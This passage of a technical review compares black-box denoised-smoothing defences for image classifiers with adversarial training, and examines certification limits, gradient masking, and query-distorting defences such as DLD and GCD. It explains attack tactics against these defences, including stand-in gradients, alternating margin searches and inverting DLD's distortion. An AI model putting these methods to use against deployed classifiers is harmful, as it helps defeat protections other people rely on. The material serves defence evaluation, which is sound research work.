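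The choice of classifier matters as much as the choice of denoiser. With the same diffusion model, changing from the ResNet-110 to the Wide-ResNet raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 10.5 points, slightly more than the diffusion model's lead over ZO-AE-DS. Crediting the denoiser with the whole difference between the vision transformer's 63.0% and ZO-AE-DS's 35.5% would therefore be misleading.

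The ImageNet results are less directly comparable, because the surrogate results above are for a ResNet-50, the diffusion results are for the much stronger BEiT, and *DeepZero* used only ten classes.

### When could feedback from the black box still help?

Feedback from the classifier helps less when the denoiser is already good. For the small denoisers on CIFAR-10, using gradients from the real classifier instead of from surrogate models raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 20% to 41%. When Jeong and Shin fine-tuned a diffusion model through the classifier, certified accuracy at that radius rose only from 50.6% to 53.3% at $\sigma = 0.5$, and standard accuracy stayed almost the same. At $\sigma = 1.0$, the gain was about 4 points. These experiments used true gradients, so estimated gradients would probably achieve less.

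Fine-tuning the classifier instead gave 52.7% at $\sigma = 0.5$, and fine-tuning both gave 53.5%. So in this case, a defender who could adjust only the denoiser would do almost as well as one who could also change the classifier. This is encouraging for ZO methods, although none of these papers fine-tunes a diffusion model with estimated gradients.

The case for feedback from the black box is strongest in an unusual domain with no good diffusion model and no public classifiers. The image-reconstruction network that Zhang and colleagues defended is an example, because a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures would not suit its crude input images. A classifier may also depend on faint textures that a general-purpose denoiser smooths away. Without a surrogate that shares this dependence, the defender can only learn about it by querying the black box.

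However, an unusual domain does not automatically favour ZO training. If the defender has plenty of images, they can train a denoiser on many noise levels without any queries, and they should try this before using billions of queries on ZO training. If images are scarce, a ZO-trained denoiser may also perform poorly, as Zhang and colleagues suspected on STL-10.

To check whether feedback has much to add, the defender can send a few hundred labelled images to the black box twice, once clean and once after adding noise and denoising, and compare the two accuracies. For 500 images, this costs about a dollar on Rekognition. If the accuracies are close, feedback can add little at that noise level. If they are far apart, a better denoiser might help, but some of the loss may be permanent because the noise has destroyed detail that the classifier needs. The vision transformer of Carlini and colleagues,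 for example, classified 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only about 85% after noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and a single denoising step.

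## How does it compare with adversarial training?

The best adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 keeps 85% accuracy under strong attacks within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. ZO-AE-DS, the zeroth-order defence with an autoencoder, has a certified accuracy of 35.5% at the same radius. The real gap is probably smaller, because accuracy under attack may overstate robustness and certified accuracy may understate it. Adversarial training is still very likely more accurate, but it changes the classifier's weights, which a defender with only query access cannot do.

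### Training against an attack

Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $J$ for its loss. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

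Projected gradient descent gives an approximate answer to the inner problem. It repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(w,\,x+\delta,\,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the perturbation back inside the budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each entry to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. After several steps, the trainer holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights as in ordinary training, using $\nabla_w J$ at the perturbed image. Each new batch needs new perturbations, because those that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

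The weight update treats the worst perturbation $\delta$ as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites Danskin's theorem to justify this. If $\delta$ really is the worst perturbation, the update direction lowers the worst-case loss, not just the loss on that one perturbed image.

A defender with only query access could run the inner loop of adversarial training, since attackers already estimate $\nabla_x J$ from queries, but could not update the weights. To estimate $\nabla_w J$, the defender would have to change a weight and query the changed model. Even with the exact gradient, the defender could not install the new weights.

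### Adversarial training for the denoiser

The defender does own the denoiser, and could train that against an attack instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(D_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the black-box model's loss on the cleaned image $z = D_\theta(x+\delta)$. Both the attack and the denoiser's update can use the same estimate $a \approx \nabla_z\,\ell(z)$. The update works as it does for the stability loss. For the attack, backpropagation continues to the denoiser's input:

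$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell \approx \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\delta}\right)^{\!\top} a .$$

Ten attack steps and one update to the defence would require 11 gradient estimates per image instead of one. For ZO-AE-DS on CIFAR-10, that would raise the total from 5.79 billion queries to about 64 billion. The defender could avoid the increase by using each estimate to update both the attack and the defence. *Adversarial Training for Free!*, a 2019 paper, reuses gradients this way in ordinary adversarial training. Its classifier has 41.47% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, compared with 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' classifier of the same architecture.

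Liu and colleagues developed ZO-Min-Max, a general zeroth-order method for min-max problems. It alternates one descent step on the minimising variables with one ascent step on the maximising variables. It can be used when only the minimising side is a black box or when both sides are. Both sides are black boxes in the denoiser defence, because both gradients pass through the hidden classifier.

They prove a convergence rate of order

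$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{d}{q},$$

for $T$ iterations, batches of $b$ examples, $q$ random directions and $d$ variables. Longer training shrinks only the first term. The last term is the familiar problem of dimension, and the defender can reduce it only with more directions or fewer variables.

The proof also assumes that the inner problem is strongly concave, so the loss has a single, clearly curved peak as a function of the perturbation. A neural network's loss usually has many peaks, so the theorem does not cover this defence. Poor gradient estimates may do more harm here than in denoised smoothing. If they make the attack weak, the denoiser learns to resist only weak attacks, and the problem will not show up in the training loss, which will be low.

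No one appears to have published a test of zeroth-order min-max training as a black-box defence. Liu and colleagues designed their method for attackers who want to fool several classifiers with one perturbation or to corrupt a model by inserting false training data (data poisoning). The survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) also uses data poisoning as its zeroth-order example. In that experiment, attacks using estimated gradients did about as much damage as attacks using true ones. This is encouraging for the optimiser but is little evidence of how well it would train a denoiser.

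Researchers have trained input-cleaning networks on adversarial examples without estimating gradients. Nayak and colleagues did so for a defender with black-box access by attacking a copy of the model. *PuriDefense* (2024) attacks undefended models with three gradient-based methods, then trains several purifiers by comparing the cleaned images with the originals. In both cases the training attack targets an undefended model and does not adapt as the purifier improves, so neither method solves the min-max problem.

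A defender could also label a set of images with the black-box model and adversarially train a new classifier on those labels. This would take one query per image, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and would use true gradients throughout. But the new classifier would replace the black box instead of protecting it, so this makes sense only if the defender can train one that is accurate enough and the provider's terms allow it.

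### The best results so far

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by their lowest accuracy under any accepted attack. The table shows the leaders in spring 2026, with accuracies in per cent and approximate model sizes.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Parameters | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
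| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The leaderboards have changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on them dates from 2024. There is no leaderboard for $\ell_2$ attacks on ImageNet.

Much of the progress since Madry and colleagues' 44.04% has come from larger models and more data. The $\ell_\infty$ leader on CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. The $\ell_2$ leader comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which also added generated images but used no external dataset. The leaderboard does not list how much computation these methods used. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier findings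 that robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model and data size but levels off near 90%.

The strongest ImageNet result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) and is not on the leaderboard. The paper trained a billion-parameter vision transformer on about a billion images. The model reached 71.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, 11.4 points above the previous record, and raised the $\ell_2$ record by 14.2 points.

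These models are far larger than the ResNet-110 that Zhang and colleagues defended, which has about 1.7 million parameters. The smallest classifier on the $\ell_2$ leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-4 with about 6 million parameters, is closer in size. Its accuracy is 88.02% without an attack and 66.09% under attack.

### A ceiling and a floor

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that computing exact worst-case accuracy within a norm ball is NP-hard, even for a single-layer network. Researchers therefore report accuracy under attack as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and certified accuracy as a lower bound.

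At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the worst-case accuracy of ZO-AE-DS is between 35.5%, its certified accuracy, and 72.2%, its accuracy without any attack. The worst-case accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 is at most 84.97%, and no certificate gives a lower bound. The difference between 84.97% and 35.5% therefore compares an upper bound for the WideResNet-70-16 with a lower bound for ZO-AE-DS.

The gap between the two bounds depends on the model. RobustBench includes a small network trained for formal verification, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its true robustness is therefore known almost exactly, but it classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly. Randomised smoothing usually leaves a wider gap, because its certificate assumes the most fragile classifier that could have produced the observed votes.

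An upper bound on robust accuracy can also fall considerably. Bunzel records that MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, reached 87.28% on the CIFAR-10 $\ell_2$ test under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues give the best-known figure as 84.33%, which puts MeanSparse behind the ordinary WideResNet-70-16. On the $\ell_\infty$ test, a classifier containing a differential-equation block dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%.

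The largest drops on the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard all involve unusual components like these. For most ordinary adversarially trained networks there, nobody has reported an attack that brings accuracy even 0.2 points below AutoAttack's result, so their upper bounds are probably fairly tight. ZO-AE-DS could be more robust than the WideResNet-70-16 at this radius only if the WideResNet's true accuracy were at least 12.7 points below the best-known figure.

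The evidence is less clear for small classifiers. The WideResNet-28-4's 66.09% falls within the possible range for ZO-AE-DS, so the published bounds do not prove which is more robust. But to match that figure, ZO-AE-DS could lose no more than six points under the worst attack, which seems unlikely. The adversarially trained network is clearly more accurate on unperturbed images, by 16 points.

### Converting between the norms

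Most adversarial training results are for $\ell_\infty$, while the smoothing certificates are for $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to $r/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget covered by an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
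| $\ell_\infty$ budget on the leaderboard | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| $\ell_2$ radius needed to cover that budget | 1.74 | 6.09 |

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.95. On CIFAR-10, this covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to about 4.4/255. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at the same noise level would require about 4 trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way.

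Stronger noise makes a certified radius of 1.74 possible in principle. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest radius that can be certified from 100,000 noisy copies is 1.90. However, certifying 1.74 would require one label to receive more than 99.97% of the votes, which is likely to happen for few images. Even with full access to the classifier, Salman and colleagues certified only 19% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0.

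The conversion is even less favourable for ImageNet. A certified radius of 0.5 does not cover any attack that changes every value of an 8-bit image, because the smallest such change has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5. These attacks may still fail, but the proof does not guarantee it.

Converting in the other direction weakens the guarantee just as much. Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 guarantees robustness to $\ell_2$ perturbations only up to 0.031, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole change into one value. The $\ell_2$ leaderboard, with its budget of 0.5, is therefore the best available match for the certified results.

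### The comparison nobody has run

Zhang and colleagues compare their defence with classifiers trained on noisy images, but not with adversarially trained ones, since they consider adversarial training inapplicable to a black box. There appears to be no direct comparison elsewhere. The leaderboard can't provide one because Croce and colleagues normally accept only defences without randomness. They say randomness often hinders attacks without making a classifier more robust, though they recognise methods with proofs, such as randomised smoothing, as an exception.

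The closest comparison is in *ADBM* (2024), which tests a diffusion-based purifier against adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Three query-based attacks, and one that transferred perturbations from undefended models, hardly lowered the purifier's accuracy. Under these attacks, it did better than the adversarially trained models, even for the perturbation norm used in their training. But the attackers knew nothing about the purifier, and it was not a denoiser trained by zeroth-order optimisation.

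A fair experiment would compare three classifiers with the same architecture, such as ResNet-110, and the same training set: an ordinary classifier with ZO-AE-DS in front, one trained on noise, and one adversarially trained for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. It would measure an upper and a lower bound for each.

For the upper bound, they would attack each complete system using true gradients, averaged over many noise samples where the system adds noise. The attacker should not be restricted just because the defender lacks access. For the lower bound, they would certify all the systems with the same noise level and number of copies, and count abstentions as errors. They should also put a denoiser in front of the adversarially trained classifier, because noise might otherwise ruin its predictions. This combination would also show whether a customer gains anything by adding a denoiser to a model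 that the provider has already adversarially trained.

### Cost, accuracy and assurance

The two methods also differ in ways that do not depend on comparing robustness figures.

| | Adversarial training | ZO-AE-DS |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The classifier's weights | Scores returned by queries |
| Classifier computation to train, CIFAR-10 | Equivalent to about 330 million queries | 5.79 billion queries |
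| Classifier runs per prediction | 1 | Usually 100 or more |
| Who benefits | Everyone who uses the model | Whoever installs the denoiser |
| Assurance | Accuracy under known attacks | A certificate for each image |

The training estimate for adversarial training assumes ten attack steps, 200 epochs and a backward pass that takes twice as long as a forward pass. On those assumptions, an owner could harden a classifier with about a seventeenth of the classifier computation that ZO-AE-DS needs. Zhang and colleagues argue that robust retraining is too computationally intensive when there are many models to protect, but on this estimate their own method needs more computation. The estimate does not apply to the leaderboard's largest models, which use far bigger networks and thousands of times more images.

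Adversarial training also loses less accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 for the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, 7.6 points for the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-110 classifies about 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so ZO-AE-DS, at 72.2%, loses about 21 points. Most of that loss comes from smoothing rather than from estimating gradients, because a classifier retrained on noise reached only 76.4%.

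If the owner trains a new classifier, they must repeat the adversarial training. A denoiser trained through one black box may work with another, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. By contrast, surrogate-trained denoisers and diffusion models have both worked with classifiers not used in their training.

The smoothed system's main advantage is its certificate, which adversarial training does not provide. Adversarial training does work, however, against attackers who lack access to the weights. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. One of the strongest, LGV, creates perturbations on a surrogate model and transfers them to the target. It succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary classifier, but only 2.17% of the time against one that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020.

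Attackers can regain some of this lost success by using robust models as surrogates, which raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from queries, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. A valid smoothing certificate would hold whichever surrogate the attacker chose, but the radii certified so far are too small to cover the largest perturbations allowed in these tests.

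## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

A smoothing certificate holds even against an attacker who knows every detail of the defence, but it covers only small changes to some images. Outside those limits, researchers have hardly tested zeroth-order defences under attack. Similar input-cleaning defences without certificates have often failed once researchers tested them properly.

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of an adaptive attack from a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Under this definition, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, knows exactly how the defence works, and is bound only by the threat model. Against ZO-AE-DS, such an attacker would have the weights of the denoiser, autoencoder and classifier, and so could compute true gradients through all three, which the defender never could.

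### Inside the certified radius

The attacker's method makes no difference inside the certified radius, because the proof depends only on how far the perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies. *Dashed Line Defense* nevertheless lists randomised smoothing among defences that often rely on obscured gradients and fail under adaptive attacks. That can be true of systems that add noise without counting votes, but a valid certificate cannot fail this way because its proof doesn't use gradients.

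The proof treats the random noise as independent of the image, so the attacker must not know the noise in advance. If a defender reused the same 100 noise patterns to save effort, an attacker who learned them could fit a perturbation to the 100 noisy copies of the image. The defender therefore has to draw fresh noise for every prediction.

Sampling error also matters more when an attacker can keep trying. With $\alpha = 0.001$, each prediction inside the radius has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong label. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one wrong label could reach 63%. The true figure would usually be far lower, because such errors are likely only when the vote is almost tied. A defender can reduce the risk by choosing a smaller $\alpha$ or limiting repeated submissions.

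### What the certificate leaves open

ZO-AE-DS classifies 36.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but cannot certify them at radius 0.5. Finding out how many of these images are vulnerable would require attacking the classifier, but Zhang and colleagues report only standard and certified accuracy for their classifiers.

Many ordinary changes to an image are also far larger than the certified radius, which cannot exceed 0.95 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 votes. Darkening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 is a change of $\ell_2$ length 2.8. A 5 × 5 pixel sticker that changes each value by 0.5 on average has a length of at least 4.3. The classifier may still handle a darker image well, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

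Customers who pay for every query may be tempted to keep the denoiser and drop the vote. If they also stop adding noise, they have no robustness guarantee. The denoiser was trained only to remove Gaussian noise. So was the U-Net, although Verma and colleagues describe their method as removing adversarial perturbations.

Classifying a single noisy copy keeps a small part of the guarantee. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower a label's share of the votes from 90% to 68%, which is still enough to win the vote. With one copy, the system could be wrong up to 32% of the time, and an attacker who submitted the image ten times would have up to a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

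The defence also does nothing for images that reach the classifier without passing through the denoiser. If a customer's server runs the denoiser but a mobile app can call the provider directly, an attacker will use the app. Even without such a gap, attackers can study the classifier through their own account with the provider. If they have a copy of the denoiser, they can look for perturbations larger than the certified radius that fool the defended classifier, without querying the customer's system.

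### The one test under attack

Zhang and colleagues did attack the network that reconstructs handwritten digits. At a perturbation length of 2, ZO-AE-DS cut the network's error from 0.493 to 0.217, almost as low as with true gradients. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.157 without a defence to 0.551 with ZO-AE-DS and 0.554 with the first-order version.

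An entirely black image would have an error of about 0.33, because MNIST digits are mostly black background. The undefended network does slightly worse than this at perturbation length 1. ZO-AE-DS does much better at lengths 1 and 2, but its error reaches 0.330 at length 4. These perturbations are not tiny, since a length of 2 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 18/255.

The value of the result depends on which system the researchers attacked. Zhang and colleagues give the norm, the budget and the number of steps, but do not say whether the attack's gradients passed through the denoiser and autoencoder. If they computed the perturbations on the original network and then fed them to the defended one, they tested only whether perturbations made for one system also harm another. The numbers are consistent with an attack on either system, because the error would grow with the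 budget in both cases.

The experimenters could easily have run a full attack, since they had the weights of every component. Until someone reports one, 0.217 is best read as a lower bound on the error an informed attacker could cause at length 2.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness because a defence can make gradients useless without removing the perturbations that fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a cleaning step rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels across a rounding threshold and change the classifier's answer.

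*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to test for this. The first runs the real defence when computing the answer but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The stand-in can be a network trained to imitate the defence or a function that returns the image unchanged. The second, for defences that use randomness, averages the gradient over many random draws.

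Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods in 2018 to break defences that depended on obscured gradients. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, whose designers had all tried to test them adaptively. No single attack strategy would have worked against all 13.

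ZO-AE-DS should be easier to test than many of these defences because its denoiser and autoencoder are ordinary networks with usable gradients, and averaging can deal with the added noise. A deployed version might still mask gradients by accident, for example if the service requires JPEG files or rounds images to 8 bits.

### A faulty evaluation and its correction

CLIPure shows how a small programming mistake can produce an impressive result. It defends CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and labels an image with the caption whose vector points in the most similar direction. CLIPure cleans the image's vector rather than its pixels, moving it in ten steps towards vectors that are more typical of clean images. To estimate how typical a vector is, CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model, while CLIPure-Cos uses the vector's similarity to that of the unfinished caption "a photo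 of a".

Zhang, Bi and colleagues first reported that CLIPure-Cos kept 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy.

Each cleaning step follows a gradient, so an attack on the whole system has to differentiate that gradient, which requires second derivatives. The researchers had left a setting in their software at its default, which discarded these second derivatives, so the attack used only part of the information it needed.

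They explain this in an appendix and report new tests. Under Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.32%. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.61%, but dropped to 0.1% when they attacked it with stand-in gradients. They conclude that both versions are vulnerable to attacks with stand-in gradients. Square Attack alone would not have revealed CLIPure-Diff's weakness. CLIPure-Diff probably resisted the random search because it adds fresh noise at every step, which makes two scores hard to compare.

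CLIPure-Cos had appeared to preserve clean accuracy because it hardly changed anything. According to Zhang, Bi and colleagues, each step was so large that the vector overshot its target and then swung back, so after an even number of steps it ended near where it had started. Under Square Attack, CLIPure-Cos had an average accuracy of 3.56% over 13 datasets, compared with 3.61% for undefended CLIP.

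There had been a warning sign on a dataset of car photographs, where CLIPure-Diff had seemed more robust at a budget of 4/255 than at 2/255. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The researchers had attributed the result to randomness.

The corrected paper's abstract and main tables keep the old figures, and its appendix still calls CLIPure-Diff the state of the art despite the 0.1% result. The new comparison with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, also looks wrong. Both have exactly the same clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, and almost no robustness. Two separately trained models would not match like that, so the researchers may have tested ordinary CLIP under all three names.

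### Compression as a defence

Räber and colleagues tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classification, which is meant to remove the perturbation along with other fine detail. The autoencoder in ZO-AE-DS also compresses and rebuilds images, so these results are relevant to how much protection the autoencoder might give by itself.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet when each of several compressors processes the images first. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and took ten steps. The stand-in gradients came from a U-Net trained to imitate each compressor.

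| Compressor | No attack | True gradients | Stand-in gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 5.19 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack using the true gradients had no effect, and replacing those gradients with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy. However, an attack using substitute gradients broke the defence.

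With CRDR, by contrast, true gradients give the stronger attack. CRDR has a realism setting, which controls how far it fills in natural-looking detail that compression removed. Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes a compressor genuinely harder to attack, and the evidence supports a modest effect. In a test on 5,000 images, raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 400 lowered the high-realism version's accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22%. At 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 31% of its accuracy without an attack, while the low-realism version kept 17%.

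Even 19.22% may be too high, since accuracy was still falling slightly between 200 and 400 steps. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 6.46% after 400 steps. Realistic compression also did not help classifiers that were already robust. It lowered the accuracy of all of the top 11 models from RobustBench when placed in front of them.

Räber and colleagues partly correct their group's earlier work, which reported promising results for compressing an image several times. They now attribute most of that apparent robustness to gradient masking, because accuracy fell sharply when they attacked through fewer rounds of compression.

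Slow defences are particularly likely not to be tested thoroughly. One diffusion-based purifier took more than an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. In published tests with a ten-step attack at 4/255, the purifier had kept 42.15% accuracy. When Räber and colleagues attacked it on a small sample at 8/255, its accuracy was about 20%.

Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern when they optimised a perturbation against an AI agent whose input images were JPEG-compressed. These defences have little in common, yet the same few methods weakened most of them. There is no good reason to expect the autoencoder in ZO-AE-DS to do better without the vote. Its training minimised squared error, which rewards fidelity and not realism. Hyperprior and JPEG, the two compressors in the table built mainly for fidelity, did worst.

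### Attackers who have only queries

Many real attackers can't compute gradients either, so they query the model repeatedly and compare the scores. They usually track the margin, which is the original top class's score minus the highest score of any other class. They keep a change to the input if it lowers the margin, and they succeed when the margin drops below zero. Providers can hinder this search by distorting the scores while leaving the top label unchanged.

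An earlier defence of this kind, called AAA, made the margin appear to move in the opposite direction, so that an attacker's progress looked like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* describes a simple way round it. The attacker looks for lower margins until progress stops, then for higher ones, and keeps alternating. This tactic reduced the accuracy of a RegNet classifier protected by the stronger version of AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%.

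The paper's own method, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), mixes correct and reversed signals. It divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$. If the true margin lies a distance $r$ above the start $b$ of its interval, the service returns scores with one of two margins:

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + h\tau - h\,r ,$$

where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Narrow alternating bands of $r$ determine which formula applies. Under the first, a smaller true margin gives a smaller returned margin. Under the second, it gives a larger one.

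For example, with the paper's settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 10 falls in a band that uses the second formula, and the service returns 6.6. If the attacker then finds a better image with a true margin of 7, the first formula applies and the service returns 8.5. The attacker sees the returned margin rise and discards the better image.

The researchers tested DLD on 1,000 ImageNet images per classifier, all correctly classified before the attack. They gave Square Attack 2,500 queries per image and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. Of the four tactics they tried, the most effective against DLD was simulated annealing, in which the attacker sometimes accepts a change that seems to weaken the attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

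| Classifier | Undefended, standard | Undefended, annealing | DLD, standard | DLD, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 58.1 | 72.3 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 61.5 | 76.4 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 81.4 |

DLD clearly stops the standard attack. But annealing is a weak attack even on an undefended classifier, where accuracy under annealing is only 3 to 5 points lower than with DLD. The figures of 60.9% to 81.4% are the worst results among four tactics, so a better-designed attack might do considerably more damage.

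The first formula always gives a margin in the upper part of the interval and the second a margin in the lower part, so each returned margin corresponds to just one true margin. An attacker who knew $\tau$ and $h$ could therefore undo the distortion, provided the service returned scores precisely enough. None of the four tactics does this. DLD also doesn't protect against attackers who use only labels, as the researchers acknowledge.

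*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* takes a more elaborate approach. Its Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) chooses the returned probabilities $\tilde p$ so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p-\tilde p\|_1 \le \xi .$$

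Here $p$ is the true probability vector, $f$ is the true margin, $\tilde f$ is the margin in the returned probabilities, and $\xi$ limits the distortion. Solving this approximately requires the classifier's Jacobian, which describes how each score changes with each pixel. Computing the Jacobian exactly requires access to the model's internals, so GCD is a defence for the model's owner to apply.

On CIFAR-10, GCD cut the success rate of the $\ell_2$ version of Square Attack from 87.76% to 4.15%, with up to 1,000 queries per image. It was less effective against the $\ell_\infty$ version, which still succeeded 30.71% of the time, and against an attack that changes only a few pixels, which succeeded 38.59% of the time.

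The researchers also tried two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer for ImageNet. The better one succeeded on 30.12% of images, compared with 40.53% for the best attack on AAA. But the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% against the same classifier and defence, so the adaptive results aren't an upper limit on what an attacker who knows the defence could achieve.

GCD changes the scores considerably. On ImageNet, the average $\ell_1$ distance between the true and returned probabilities was 0.58, so about 29% of the probability moved between classes. This distance exceeds the stated limit of $\xi = 0.5$, perhaps because GCD rescales the probabilities and restores the top label after applying the limit.

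### What distorted scores do to the defender

Distorted scores also spoil the gradient estimates of a customer who is training a denoiser. Neither paper tests this, but the formulas for DLD suggest that the slope of the margin would be 0.7 times its true value where the first formula applies and −0.3 times where the second does. The negative slope would make training push the denoiser in the wrong direction.

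The jumps between bands would do more harm. When a small step moves the true margin from one band to the next, the returned margin jumps by about $r$. With $r = 1$ and a step size of $\mu = 0.005$, the finite difference is about 200, whatever the true slope. Larger values of $r$ could produce estimates above 1,000. By comparison, rounding errors of 0.005 in the loss change a component of the estimate by at most 2.

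GCD may be less harmful to training. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the returned scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true gradient of the margin. Following a direction 27 degrees off still achieves 89% of the steepest possible descent. However, the errors are systematic, so averaging over a large batch would not remove them the way it removes RGE's random errors.

The provider can avoid the conflict by returning true scores to a customer it trusts. If the provider uses DLD, the customer could instead ask for $\tau$ and $h$ and recover the margins. After training, the distortion no longer matters to the customer, because both defences preserve the top label and the smoothing vote uses only labels.

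The same caution applies to customers' own outputs. If they publish the share of votes for each label, attackers working outside the certified radius can use it as a smooth score to guide their search. Publishing only the winning label slows the search but can't prevent it.

### Testing a defence trained from queries

A sound evaluation would start by stating what the attacker knows and may change. For a ZO-trained defence, the attacker should have the weights of the denoiser, autoencoder and classifier, the noise level and the number of votes, but not the random noise. Researchers who train through a simulated black box have all of this information. Nayak and colleagues gave attackers only query access to their data-free defence, so its results are hard to compare with results against attackers who know this much.

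The researchers should attack the complete system that a customer would run. If the customer will use 100 votes, testing with 100,000 makes the defence look stronger than it will be in use. They should also report how often the attack causes abstentions, and test the denoiser without the vote if anyone might use it that way.

Researchers should check gradient-based attacks for gradient masking in several ways. They should add attack steps until accuracy stops falling, since CRDR looked almost twice as robust with ten steps as with 400. Accuracy should also fall close to zero as the perturbation budget becomes very large. If a gradient-free attack, or one that uses stand-in or random gradients, does as well as the attack that uses the true gradients, something is wrong with the main attack.

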